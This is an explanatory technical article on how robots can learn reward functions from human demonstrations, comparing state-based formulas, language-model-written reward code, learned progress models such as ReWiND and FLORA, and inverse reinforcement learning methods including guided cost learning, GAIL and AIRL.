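# Learning robot reward functions from human demonstrations without privileged state or online retraining

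## Why a robot needs a reward it can learn from demonstrations

In robotics, reward learning means training a model to score a robot's behaviour, so that the robot can practise a task and keep the behaviour that scores well. This reward model can be trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of people completing tasks by hand or by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). The trained model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a number. If its parameters stay fixed while the robot practises, it is called a frozen reward. Roboticists want rewards of this kind because the alternatives tend to require new human work for every task, or measurements that a robot outside the laboratory doesn't have.

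### One task, in the terms of the field

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table that holds an orange cup and a red plate. A camera watches, and the instruction is "put the orange cup on the red plate". *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to a pair of low-cost arms, and the numbers here come from that set-up. The robot receives an *observation* thirty times a second, made up of the current camera images and the positions of its joints and grippers. It then carries out an *action*, here a target position for every joint. The *policy* is the program that maps the observation and the instruction to the action. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the cup is on the plate or after 250 steps, a little over eight seconds. A *rollout* is a recording of one attempt by the robot's own policy.

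Each action a robot takes changes the scene and therefore its next observation. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that completing a task depends on these physical effects, not on a plausible-looking sequence of motions. For example, a gripper can close beside the cup and then move to the plate without carrying anything.

A *reward* is a number $r_t$ attached to each step $t$, and the *return* is what an entire attempt $\tau$ adds up to:

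$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one point for a cup reaching the plate adds about 0.28 to the return at step 125 but only about 0.08 at step 250, so a faster success earns a higher return. Some papers, such as *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), don't use a discount. *Reinforcement learning* is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

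### What copying can and cannot do

The simplest way to train a policy, *behaviour cloning*, uses no reward. A person teleoperates the arm through the cup task several times, the software stores each observation with the action the person chose, and supervised learning trains the policy to reproduce those actions. According to *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, this method removes the need to design a reward and much of the risk of exploration.

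The training error in direct imitation, however, measures agreement with the person's joint commands, not whether the task succeeds. A policy that matches those commands everywhere but is off by one centimetre at the moment of grasping has a small error, even though it fails to pick up the object. The lecture slides in Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards* list the lack of reasoning about outcomes as the first weakness of direct imitation.

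A second weakness appears when the policy runs by itself. The demonstrations contain only situations that a competent person got into. A small error moves the arm slightly outside them, where the policy is less accurate, so the next error is larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) discusses this as covariate shift and compounding errors. If the policy errs with probability one in a thousand at each familiar-looking step and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error, the expected number of wrong steps over 250 steps is about 29, compared with 0.25 if errors were independent. Doubling the length of the task raises it to about 107, nearly four times as many. This is the quadratic growth that *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives as the worst case for behaviour cloning. DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces the growth to linear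 by running the policy, having an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and resuming training on the enlarged dataset.

The worst case can be even worse for robots, whose actions are often continuous quantities such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting the error of a broad class of policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable and smooth systems. This result describes the worst case rather than predicting typical error, and practitioners have ways to avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for predicting several actions at a time and for collecting demonstrations that deliberately stray from the ideal path.

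Behaviour cloning has further limits unrelated to error growth. It generally needs new demonstrations for each new task, which take someone more hours to record. It also can't learn from the robot's own failures. If the arm drops the cup forty times, copying the forty recordings would teach it to drop cups. Amin and colleagues also note that an imitating policy can at best perform as well as its data.

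### Learning from attempts, and what that requires

Reinforcement learning can use the forty dropped cups. The robot attempts the task, the reward scores what happened, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The Stanford slides include a 2023 comparison by Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues that began from 50 demonstrations. Direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 62% of the time. The reward for that policy was a classifier for successful end states.

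Without a reward, the algorithm has no basis for ranking one attempt above another, and with a carelessly designed one it may rank the wrong attempts highest. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that reward design is hard in practice and that optimisation can exploit a reward in ways its designer did not intend. For example, an arm rewarded for a short distance between cup and plate may learn to shove the cup against the plate's rim and leave it there.

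Rewards also differ in how often they provide information. A *sparse* reward for the cup task is 0 at every step until the cup stands on the plate, and then 1. This reward is unambiguous, but it gives zero both to an attempt that knocks the cup over and to one that carries it to within a finger's width of the plate. If the policy rarely succeeds, nearly all its attempts score zero and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish between them. A *dense* reward provides information at every step. It might be 0.2 when the gripper reaches the cup, 0.5 when the cup leaves the table and 0.9 when the cup is above the plate, and fall again if the cup slips.

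Zhang and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on eight tasks in the simulated benchmark Meta-World that the policy had not been trained on. After 100,000 steps of practice, policies given only a sparse bonus for success had success rates near zero, lower than the policy they started from. Policies that also received ReWiND's learned dense reward succeeded 79% of the time. Density alone does not explain the improvement, because an earlier dense learned reward led to only about half that success rate. In an experiment on the real arms, the ReWiND reward raised average success from 12% to 68%, while the earlier reward raised it from 8% to 10%.

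Sparse rewards can also work. Amin and colleagues trained policies to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso using little more than a label for how each attempt ended and some human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, they more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. But their policy had first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so it often succeeded from the start. They also trained a *value function*, a model that predicts the total future reward from a given situation, which turns the final label into feedback on the steps that led to it. A policy that succeeds less often has a greater need for a reward that distinguishes among its failures.

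### The argument for learning the reward

A robot policy built on a large pretrained model takes instructions in ordinary language, and its developers expect it to attempt hundreds of tasks. This range of tasks is the first reason to use learned rewards.

A person or a program must judge the robot's performance on each of those tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that improving a policy, selecting its training data and monitoring it at work all require knowing whether the behaviour satisfied the task. In mathematics or programming, a simple automatic check often exists. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains that robotics lacks one because success has to be inferred from imperfect sensors, testing takes time on physical machines, and performance often varies by degrees that a single pass-or-fail label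 doesn't record.

The number of hand-written reward rules grows with the number of tasks. Liang and colleagues illustrate the usual recipe with a bowl, combining its distance to the target with a condition that it rests on the plate with the gripper open. The same rule works for a cup with little change, but almost none of it applies to folding a towel, where "distance to the target" has no meaning. Language models can now write such rules as code, which saves labour, but the code still requires the objects' positions as input. Human judges can handle any task, but they are slow and expensive, and a person can hardly score thirty frames a second for hours.

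Many demonstrations already exist. Zhang and colleagues drew about 356,000 recordings with some 59,000 distinct instructions from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection that pools data from many robots. A reward model can use this material more freely than a policy can. A policy has to output joint commands for one arm, so another robot's commands may be useless to it, whereas a reward model that reads only images and text needs no commands. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on both the pooled recordings and their own, but trained the policy only on their own.

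These points favour a single model, trained on demonstrations, that takes the instruction as an input and scores any task. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is an old idea called inverse reinforcement learning, but its classic methods need demonstrations of the exact task being rewarded. Researchers now hope that a model trained on many tasks will score one it has never seen. This is the weakest step in the argument, because demonstrations show success while a practising robot mostly fails, so a model trained on many demonstrations may still judge failures poorly. After surveying roughly 150 ways of judging robots, Wan and colleagues conclude that more frequent and easily obtained judgments tend to be less trustworthy.

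### Would better imitation be enough?

Imitation has improved so fast that a sceptic could still doubt that robots need rewards. The most striking evidence comes from the robotics company Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. A pretrained model was given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and then performed the task with 59% success, averaged over ten tasks. Five minutes of data per task raised that to 83%. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a policy that matches specialised ones and carries out some tasks that were not in its training data. If a new task needs only five minutes of demonstration, the need to collect new demonstrations is a much weaker objection to imitation.

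The case for learning from a reward is stronger where reliability matters. The GEN-1.5 tasks are short and simple, and an 83% success rate still means about one failure in every six attempts. GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, reached 99% on several tasks with about an hour of robot data each, but its training includes reinforcement learning. The company credits learning from experience with part of the model's speed, which can exceed that of the demonstrations. Practice after imitation also produced large gains in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), where reinforcement learning raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, and success on a task with a cup from 33.3% to 83.3%. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects imitation followed by fine-tuning to fall short in general, and calls it untenable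 for people to keep correcting the robot by hand for every new task.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) falls between the two camps. It reports that a fleet of 96 robots raised its success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3% without new demonstrations. The robots learned by plain imitation of their own successful attempts, concentrating on moments that resembled their failures. Human operators still had to label each attempt as a success or failure, so better imitation does not remove the need for judgment. But that judgment may not have to be dense, since one such label per attempt was enough for a policy that already succeeded about four times in five.

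That leaves two uses for learned rewards: replacing human labelling, and guiding policies that succeed too rarely for a single success-or-failure bit to help. Vedder would use simulators for the second, where a program can look up the exact position of every object. Much of the case for learned rewards depends on whether a robot on a real table can do without that information.

### What a learned reward has to do

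Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for a reward model used to train a robot. It should be informative even while the robot is failing, so that a cup dropped beside the plate scores differently from a cup never touched. It should extend to tasks outside its training data. It should also stay reliable across the varied behaviour of a learning robot, which will approach the cup at angles and speeds that no demonstrator would choose.

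According to the ReWiND paper, earlier methods met these demands only under unrealistic conditions. Some assumed access to the true state of the world, such as exact object positions, another needed thousands of demonstrations, and others trained the reward model from scratch while the policy was learning. ReWiND instead assumes about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, along with the public recordings, and trains its model to estimate how much of a task is complete.

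This work uses "new task" loosely. The cup instruction is in the list of training tasks for the real arms, and the test differed in the position of the plate, which was farther away than in the training data. People also still signaled success and put the cup back after each attempt.

Both the policy and the reward model can be updated during practice. *Training the policy online* means updating the policy on attempts it has just made. *Retraining the reward online* means updating the reward model on those same attempts, as adversarial methods do when they train it to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's. ReWiND trains its policy online but keeps its reward model fixed. In the real-robot experiments, the reward model finished training before the policy started practising. The policy practised for about an hour, or 50,000 steps, and the same video and instruction would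 have received the same score throughout.

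## Rewards that read the true state of the world

An engineer who knows where the cup and the plate are can write a frozen reward as a formula instead of learning it. The formula needs no demonstrations and stays the same however long the policy trains. But it does need *privileged state*, meaning exact facts about the world that a simulator or special instruments supply and the robot's own sensors do not. The cup's position is privileged, but the angle of the robot's elbow isn't, because an encoder in the joint measures it.

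### The cup reward as a formula

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, wrote a reward of this kind for each of 50 simulated tasks with the same robot arm. The rewards range from 0 to 10, with 10 for a solved task. A simplified version for the cup task needs three positions: the gripper $h$, the cup $c$, and the spot $p$ on the plate where the cup should end up. It first turns a distance $d$, in metres, into a score:

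$$L(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 0.05\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+9\left(\frac{d-0.05}{d_0}\right)^2} & d>0.05\end{cases}$$

Here $d_0$ is the same distance at the start of the attempt. The score is 1 within five centimetres and shrinks smoothly beyond that. The reward at step $t$ is then

$$r_t=\begin{cases}10 & \lVert c-p\rVert\le 0.05 \text{ and the gripper is open}\\[4pt] 2L(\lVert h-c\rVert)+G_t\,\bigl(1+5L(\lVert c-p\rVert)\bigr) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

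where $G_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cup clear of the table and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gripper starts 20 centimetres from the cup and the cup starts 30 centimetres from its spot on the plate. The first step earns about 0.3. Lifting the cup raises the reward to 3.7, carrying it halfway raises it to 5.5, and holding it just above the plate earns 8. Letting go earns 10.

A robot with only cameras and joint encoders can compute $h$ from its joint angles and link lengths, and it can measure how far its gripper is open. It can't compute any complete term of the formula, because the gripper-to-cup distance, the cup-to-plate distance, the grasp test and the success test all depend on the cup's position. It can estimate that position from images, but an error of three centimetres is significant when the success threshold is five centimetres.

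Exact state does not guarantee a good reward, either. If the attempt ends at success, as it does in the ReWiND set-up, this formula can reward hovering more than finishing the task. An arm that holds the cup over the plate with 100 steps left can release it and collect 10 once, or hover and collect 8 at every step, for a total of about 507 with a discount of 0.99. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of hovering as an example of reward hacking. One remedy is to run every attempt to a fixed length, so that success keeps earning 10 a step.

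*Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the benchmark's first rewards were all adapted from a single reward for carrying an object past a wall. For some tasks, optimising the adapted reward never produced a policy with a high success rate.

### Language models as reward programmers

Writing such formulas is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own designs suboptimal. Three systems from 2023 use the language model GPT-4 for this job. They differ in how much freedom they give the model and in who checks its work.

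Eureka gives the model the most freedom. The prompt contains a task description and the simulator's source code, which shows the model which variables it can use but omits any existing reward. The model writes 16 candidate rewards as Python functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate in a fast simulator and measures the policies with a *fitness function*, a trusted test of the task such as whether the object reached its target. It then returns the best candidate to the model with a log of how the value of each reward term changed during training. The model uses this log to change a weight, rewrite a term or add one, and the cycle runs five times. The resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of tasks in a suite of 29 simulated environments.

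This search depends on fast simulation as much as on the language model, because a single run trains up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues made five runs per environment. If each policy needed about an hour of practice, as in ReWiND's real-robot experiments, training 80 policies on one pair of arms would take about two working weeks.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human feedback to revise reward code written by a language model. The model gets a compact description of the robot and objects as Python classes, some helper functions and, optionally, a solved example from another task. The system runs the code and returns any error messages to the model, which cuts the share of broken programs from about 10% to nearly zero. After the policy has trained, a user watches a video of it and comments in ordinary language, for instance that the robot should open the cabinet by its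 handle, and the model revises the reward. Even without such comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks.

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the model much less freedom. The model first describes the desired motion by filling in a template, then sets the weights and targets of reward terms that people wrote beforehand. A planner then searches the simulator for actions that score well, without any policy training, and runs fast enough for the user to watch and correct the robot as it moves. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a version that chose from a list of ready-made skills. Without the template, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

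*ARM-FM* (2025) continues this line of work, using foundation models to generate *reward machines*, small diagrams of a task's stages with rewards attached to the steps between them. In its Meta-World experiments, the policy still observes the objects' positions and orientations.

### The case for staying in simulation

The best defence of state-based rewards is that the robot needs them only during training. A simulator already stores every object's position, so reading it takes no extra work and introduces no measurement error. An engineer can train the policy on rendered camera images while computing the reward from the cup's coordinates, then run the policy on a real robot without the reward. A shadow across the table or a second cup of nearly the same orange doesn't affect the reward, because neither changes the coordinates it uses. On this view, rewards computed from images are unnecessary.

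*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from π0, a policy that takes images and text as input, and trains it further on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. In the baseline runs, the only reward is the simulator's signal that the task is complete.

The code-writing systems provide encouraging evidence about leaving the simulator, but it supports a narrower claim than the argument makes. Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulation on generated rewards and ran them on a real arm, which picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another. The transfer required only minor calibration and some random noise during training. However, the policies needed object positions as input. On the real arm, one program outlined each object in the camera image, a depth camera added distances, and a further step estimated the object's position. The real-robot version of Language to Rewards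 used a similar chain of detectors for pushing and grasping. It also needed an extra reward term for slow, steady movement, because the planner had produced manoeuvres that the hardware could not perform.

These experiments show that a policy trained on exact positions can tolerate estimated ones. A policy that works directly from camera images must also handle the difference between rendered and real images. It can in principle do so, and for rigid objects on a table the argument for simulation is stronger than many papers on learned rewards suggest.

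### Towels, liquids, stains and homes

Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but problems arise with objects that have no such short description, including everyday ones. When Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from Language to Rewards to their own tasks, it could not handle objects such as an office chair because it represented each object as a single point. Their own system could use a cloud of points on the chair's surface.

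A towel is harder because its shape changes with every touch. A simulator can represent it as a mesh and supply the exact position of every point. Someone must still define "folded" as a condition on those points, and the simulated cloth must bend and slide enough like real cloth for the learned motions to work. On a real table, the first fold hides most of the towel's surface. The outcome labels that Amin and colleagues used for laundry folding avoid this problem because they don't require measuring the cloth.

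Success is easier to define for liquids. "The glass is three-quarters full" is a clear condition, and a simulator that tracks the water can check it, although simulating a splash takes far more computation than simulating a block. The main difficulty is measuring the water level in a real glass, which may be opaque or hidden behind the gripper. Gao and colleagues point out that even a clear image can leave an object's mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain.

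Stains have no ready-made definition in a simulator. A programmer can add a "dirt" variable to a simulated plate and reward the robot for reducing it to zero. The reward will measure that variable exactly, but the programmer invented the variable, and it may have little to do with dried egg. In an example about washing a cup, Gao and colleagues note that "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion". Better reward-writing models don't remove this problem. Eureka can search through thousands of formulas, but only if somebody supplies a fitness function that measures success.

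A cluttered home combines these difficulties and adds another, because a hand-written formula covers only the objects its author listed. An arm that knocked a wine glass off the table on its way to the plate would still earn the full cup reward described above. An engineer can add a term for the glass, but not for everything in a stranger's kitchen, and would first have to build a simulated copy of that kitchen. The scope of the simulation argument therefore depends more on how much of the world someone has already modelled than on the robot.

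### Measuring or tracking the state instead

Engineers can also measure some of the state in the real world. The oldest way is to add markers or sensors to the scene. In their robot experiments, Yu and colleagues located the table surface with an AprilTag, a printed square pattern that a camera can locate precisely. Tags, scales and motion-capture cameras work well in a laboratory or at a fixed factory station, but they are poorly suited to a towel or to a robot that meets new objects every day.

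Tracking software needs no changes to the objects. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes SPARTA, which follows the outlines of objects through a video and uses them to score progress. The survey also includes Rewarding DINO, which trains a small network on image and text features to rank situations as a hand-written reward would.

FLORA, the method in *Beyond Pixels*, is the most direct attempt to keep rewards written as code without using privileged state. A person or a detector marks the gripper, the object and the target once for each type of task. In each new attempt, FLORA finds those regions again in the first frame, tracks points on them in 3D, and expresses the points relative to the objects rather than the camera. A language model then writes a program that turns these tracks into a progress score $\phi$, and a numerical optimiser sets the program's constants. The search for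 a program uses five demonstrations and no practice by the robot. It favours programs whose score rises during a demonstration and which correctly identify the current stage of the task.

FLORA also deals with hovering. It adds to the success signal the quantity

$$\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

which rewards a *change* in progress rather than its level. This technique is called potential-based shaping. With $\phi = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that hovers over the plate now loses 0.08 at each step. These differences nearly cancel over a whole attempt, so a cup that the robot lifts and then drops would earn about as much as one it never touched. FLORA therefore adds a bonus for the furthest milestone the robot has reached, which a later drop doesn't erase.

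Xu and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under their full shaped reward is also optimal under the success signal alone. The proof doesn't cover how quickly a robot finds such a policy. Any error in the success signal also carries over to the shaped reward.

FLORA clearly outperformed ReWiND in experiments on a real arm. After 20 minutes of practice with FLORA, the robot opened a box in all 20 trials and inserted a peg in all 20. With a version of ReWiND that also trained on demonstrations of these tasks, it succeeded in 8 and 5 trials. After an hour, it could unscrew a light bulb in 9 of 20 trials with FLORA and none with the ReWiND version. FLORA's box-opening reward also worked, without retraining, with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees (15 of 20 trials) and with two new boxes (18 and 17). ReWiND succeeded in 2 trials with the turned camera and none with the new boxes.

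An ablation in simulation helps explain why. Xu and colleagues replaced the written program with a neural network that used the same tracks. The network's scores followed the course of successful demonstrations slightly better (a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97), but they were worse at ranking good and bad attempts (0.60 instead of 0.80). The written program therefore seems to help in scoring the failures that demonstrations leave out.

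FLORA's tasks suit its method, though, because a box lid, a peg and a bulb keep their shape, so a few points can describe them. The gripper and objects also stayed in view in the simulated tests. Even so, a large shift in the objects' starting positions cut the ranking correlation from 0.80 to 0.57. FLORA also needs five demonstrations and a separate program for each type of task, whereas ReWiND's single model accepts any instruction.

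### Four places where ground truth can enter

Papers often describe a method as free of privileged state when they mean only that the reward model works from images. Ground truth can enter a robot's training in four places, and removing it from one does not remove it from the others:

- the policy's input
- the reward's input
- the labels that train the reward
- the success signal and the resets between attempts

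The first two are separate even in a simulator. Meta-World's policies observe the object's position and usually the goal's, but *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that this is not enough to compute the benchmark's reward. The reward also depends on where the gripper's finger pads are and where the object and gripper started. The paper's experiments therefore gave the reward model extra state variables. The table places five of the set-ups on this grid.

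| Set-up | Policy's input | Reward's input | Labels that train the reward | Success signal and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, Yu and colleagues | Object and goal positions | Simulator state | None; people wrote the formula | Simulator |
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | Simulator state | Simulator state | None; a language model wrote the code | Simulator, whose fitness function also picks the reward |
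| Text2Reward on a real arm, Xie and colleagues | Object positions: exact in training, estimated on the arm | Simulator state | None; a language model wrote the code | Simulator, sometimes with a person's comments |
| DenseReward on LIBERO, Fang and colleagues | Images and text | Images and text | Simulator state, for simulated recordings | Simulator |
| ReWiND on real arms, Zhang and colleagues | Images, joint positions and text | Images and text | Position of each frame in a successful demonstration | A person |

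DenseReward uses a simulator's state to prepare training data for a reward model that never receives state as input and can score a real robot's video. Each frame of the simulated training videos has a score, and the state determines when the stages on which those scores are based begin. For example, the grasp stage starts when the gripper touches the object, and the lift stage starts when the object leaves the table. The software also uses state to discard recordings that are supposed to show a missed grasp but in which the object has moved, because the gripper may have caught it by accident.

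This seems a sensible use of privileged state, because the simulator is needed only once, before any robot practises. But it limits the reward model to what the simulator can represent, so the same difficulties with towels and stains remain. The model's average error was 0.081 on videos from the simulator that produced these labels and 0.259 on recordings of real robots. Simulation may not fully explain this gap, since real recordings also made up only about a ninth of the dataset.

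Fang and colleagues reintroduced ground truth when they trained policies. On LIBERO, they added the model's score to the simulator's own success signal, and on a real arm they also kept a separate signal for task completion. In another test, the robot tried 28 possible movements from the same situation, scored each resulting image and carried out the highest-scoring one. This required the simulator to restore the scene after every try, and a real robot cannot undo its movements that way.

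FLORA keeps simulator state out of both the reward's input and its labels, but it also builds on a separate success signal. ReWiND's success bonus depends on a person's signal, which Zhang and colleagues keep for two reasons. Someone has to put the cup back after each attempt anyway, and a fixed threshold on the reward model's output would not work as a success test because the range of scores varies between unfamiliar tasks. A score of 0.8 might mean a finished task for one instruction and a near miss for another.

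A reward model can also learn to detect success as a separate output. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether the task is complete at each frame, using the end of each successful demonstration as the positive example. Operators sometimes kept recording after they had finished, so the team inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

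## Rewards that must be retrained while the policy learns

Inverse reinforcement learning derives a reward from demonstrations instead of from the state of the world. Given recordings of people putting the cup on the plate, it finds a reward under which their behaviour is nearly optimal. The main methods do this by comparing the demonstrations with the robot's own attempts. Those attempts change as the policy improves, so the reward has to change with them.

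### Many rewards explain the same demonstrations

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this problem in 2000. Its basic difficulty is ambiguity. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) points out that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Less trivial rewards can also be wrong. Suppose every cup demonstration ends with the cup on the plate, the gripper open and the arm back at the left of the table. A reward for any one of these fits the recordings, but a robot rewarded only for the arm's position would just move its arm to the left.

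The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice. It assumes that people usually act well but not perfectly, and that the probability of an attempt $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $Z_\theta$ adds up the numerator over all possible attempts so that the probabilities sum to one. An attempt worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere is now a poor explanation, because it makes a clean transfer of the cup no likelier than random flailing. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded demonstrations most probable, and the gradient of their log-probability is

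$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{demonstrations}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\bigr]$$

Each update raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what a robot acting on the current reward would do. For example, a policy trained on the mistaken reward for moving the arm left does so but leaves the cup alone. The arm's final position is then the same in both averages and cancels out. The cup's position differs, which the demonstrations alone could not show, so the update adds reward for a cup on the plate.

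Estimating the second average takes a lot of work because it requires attempts from a policy that performs well under the current reward. Early algorithms solved for such a policy after every change to the reward, using an exact model of how the world responds to each action. A robot without such a model would have to practise again after every update.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, by Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2023), makes this inner problem easier by starting the learner's attempts from situations in the demonstrations. The policy no longer has to discover the whole task by exploration, which in the worst case reduces the exploration needed exponentially. A simulator can easily start an attempt with the cup already in the air, but on a real table someone has to set up that position. The method keeps the outer loop, so the reward still changes during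 training.

### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues reversed the nesting. Instead of training a complete policy for every reward update, they updated the reward inside a single run of policy training. (They wrote in terms of a cost to minimise, which is a reward with its sign changed.) The loop has three steps:

1. The robot makes a few attempts with its current controller, and the software adds them to a pool of all attempts so far.
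2. The reward model takes several gradient steps. The pool stands in for the second average, with each attempt weighted by $\exp R_\theta(\tau)/q(\tau)$, where $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the controllers used so far would produce it. The weight corrects for the difference between the attempts the robot made and those the current reward calls for.
3. The controller takes a limited step towards higher reward, and the loop starts again.

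Two extra terms keep the learned reward simple. One penalises abrupt changes in the reward's slope. The other encourages the reward to rise throughout a demonstration, which is an early use of the idea that demonstrations make steady progress.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate in a dish rack. A reward formula they wrote by hand for this task had produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. The learned reward led to 100% success, including when they reused it to train new policies for other slots in the rack.

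In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through camera features. When Finn and colleagues kept updating the reward as the policy learned, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time, averaged over two positions of the target cup. When they instead trained a new policy on the reward they had already learned, success fell to 34%. They attributed the drop to the 25 to 30 demonstrations covering little of the possible variation, and said that attempts at the new position help the reward model distinguish success from failure there. They concluded that on such tasks one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

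The pouring result illustrates the problem with frozen rewards, though two tasks are a small sample. A reward that is good enough to train one policy while adapting to it may, once frozen, work poorly for training the next. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn rewards directly from image pixels and failed, because the demonstrations left too much undetermined.

### A classifier as the reward

If the aim is a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, the reward may only be a means to that end. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL, a method based on this view, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. In the proof,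 rewards enforce this match, and nothing requires them to be useful afterwards.

GAIL enforces the match with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. In each round, the policy attempts the task, the discriminator takes a training step on those attempts and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a limited step towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The method is adversarial because the policy is trained to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies, while the discriminator is trained to classify that behaviour correctly.

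For a situation $s$, let $p_E(s)$ be the share of time the expert demonstrator spends there and $p_\pi(s)$ the policy's share. With equal amounts of data from both, the ideal discriminator's output is

$$D(s)=\frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_\pi(s)}$$

One common way to turn it into a reward is

$$r(s)=\log D(s)-\log\bigl(1-D(s)\bigr)=\log\frac{p_E(s)}{p_\pi(s)}$$

Ho and Ermon label the classes in reverse and use a single logarithm, but the principle is the same. The reward is positive where the policy spends too little time and negative where it spends too much. The table shows this for two situations in the cup task. In the first, the gripper holds the cup. In the second, the cup leans against the plate's rim, as it does briefly in a few demonstrations.

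| Situation and stage of training | Demonstrator's share | Policy's share | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the cup, early | 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| Holding the cup, once the policy matches | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cup against the rim, early | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Cup against the rim, if the policy stays there half the time | 0.2% | 50% | 0.004 | −5.5 |

An engineer might freeze the final discriminator and use it to train a second policy from scratch. If the first policy matched the demonstrator perfectly, the reward is zero in every situation both visited, so holding the cup earns no more than waiting beside it. The discriminator may still give a knocked-over cup a low score if its training data includes old attempts. If it trains only on recent attempts, nothing keeps that score low after the first policy stops knocking cups over.

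A discriminator frozen early in training gives scores far from zero, but they reflect what the policy was neglecting at that moment. Leaning the cup against the rim earns 3.0 a step and holding it earns 2.3, so a policy trained on these scores can do best by leaving the cup there. In adversarial training, the reward for leaning the cup would fall to −5.5 as the policy kept doing it, but the frozen reward stays at 3.0. The later section on how far to trust a frozen reward gives measured cases of such exploitation.

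### A reward that could outlast its policy

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) is meant to recover a reusable reward while keeping the efficiency of the classifier. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL and described how a reward that speeds up learning in one environment may stop producing the best behaviour when the environment responds differently to the robot's actions, for example because a cup is heavier or a table is more slippery.

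AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out as

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses that action. Software can compute this probability directly, so the discriminator has to learn only $f$. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 as before, but now $\exp f$ equals the policy's action probability instead of vanishing. Information about which actions are better therefore survives in $f$.

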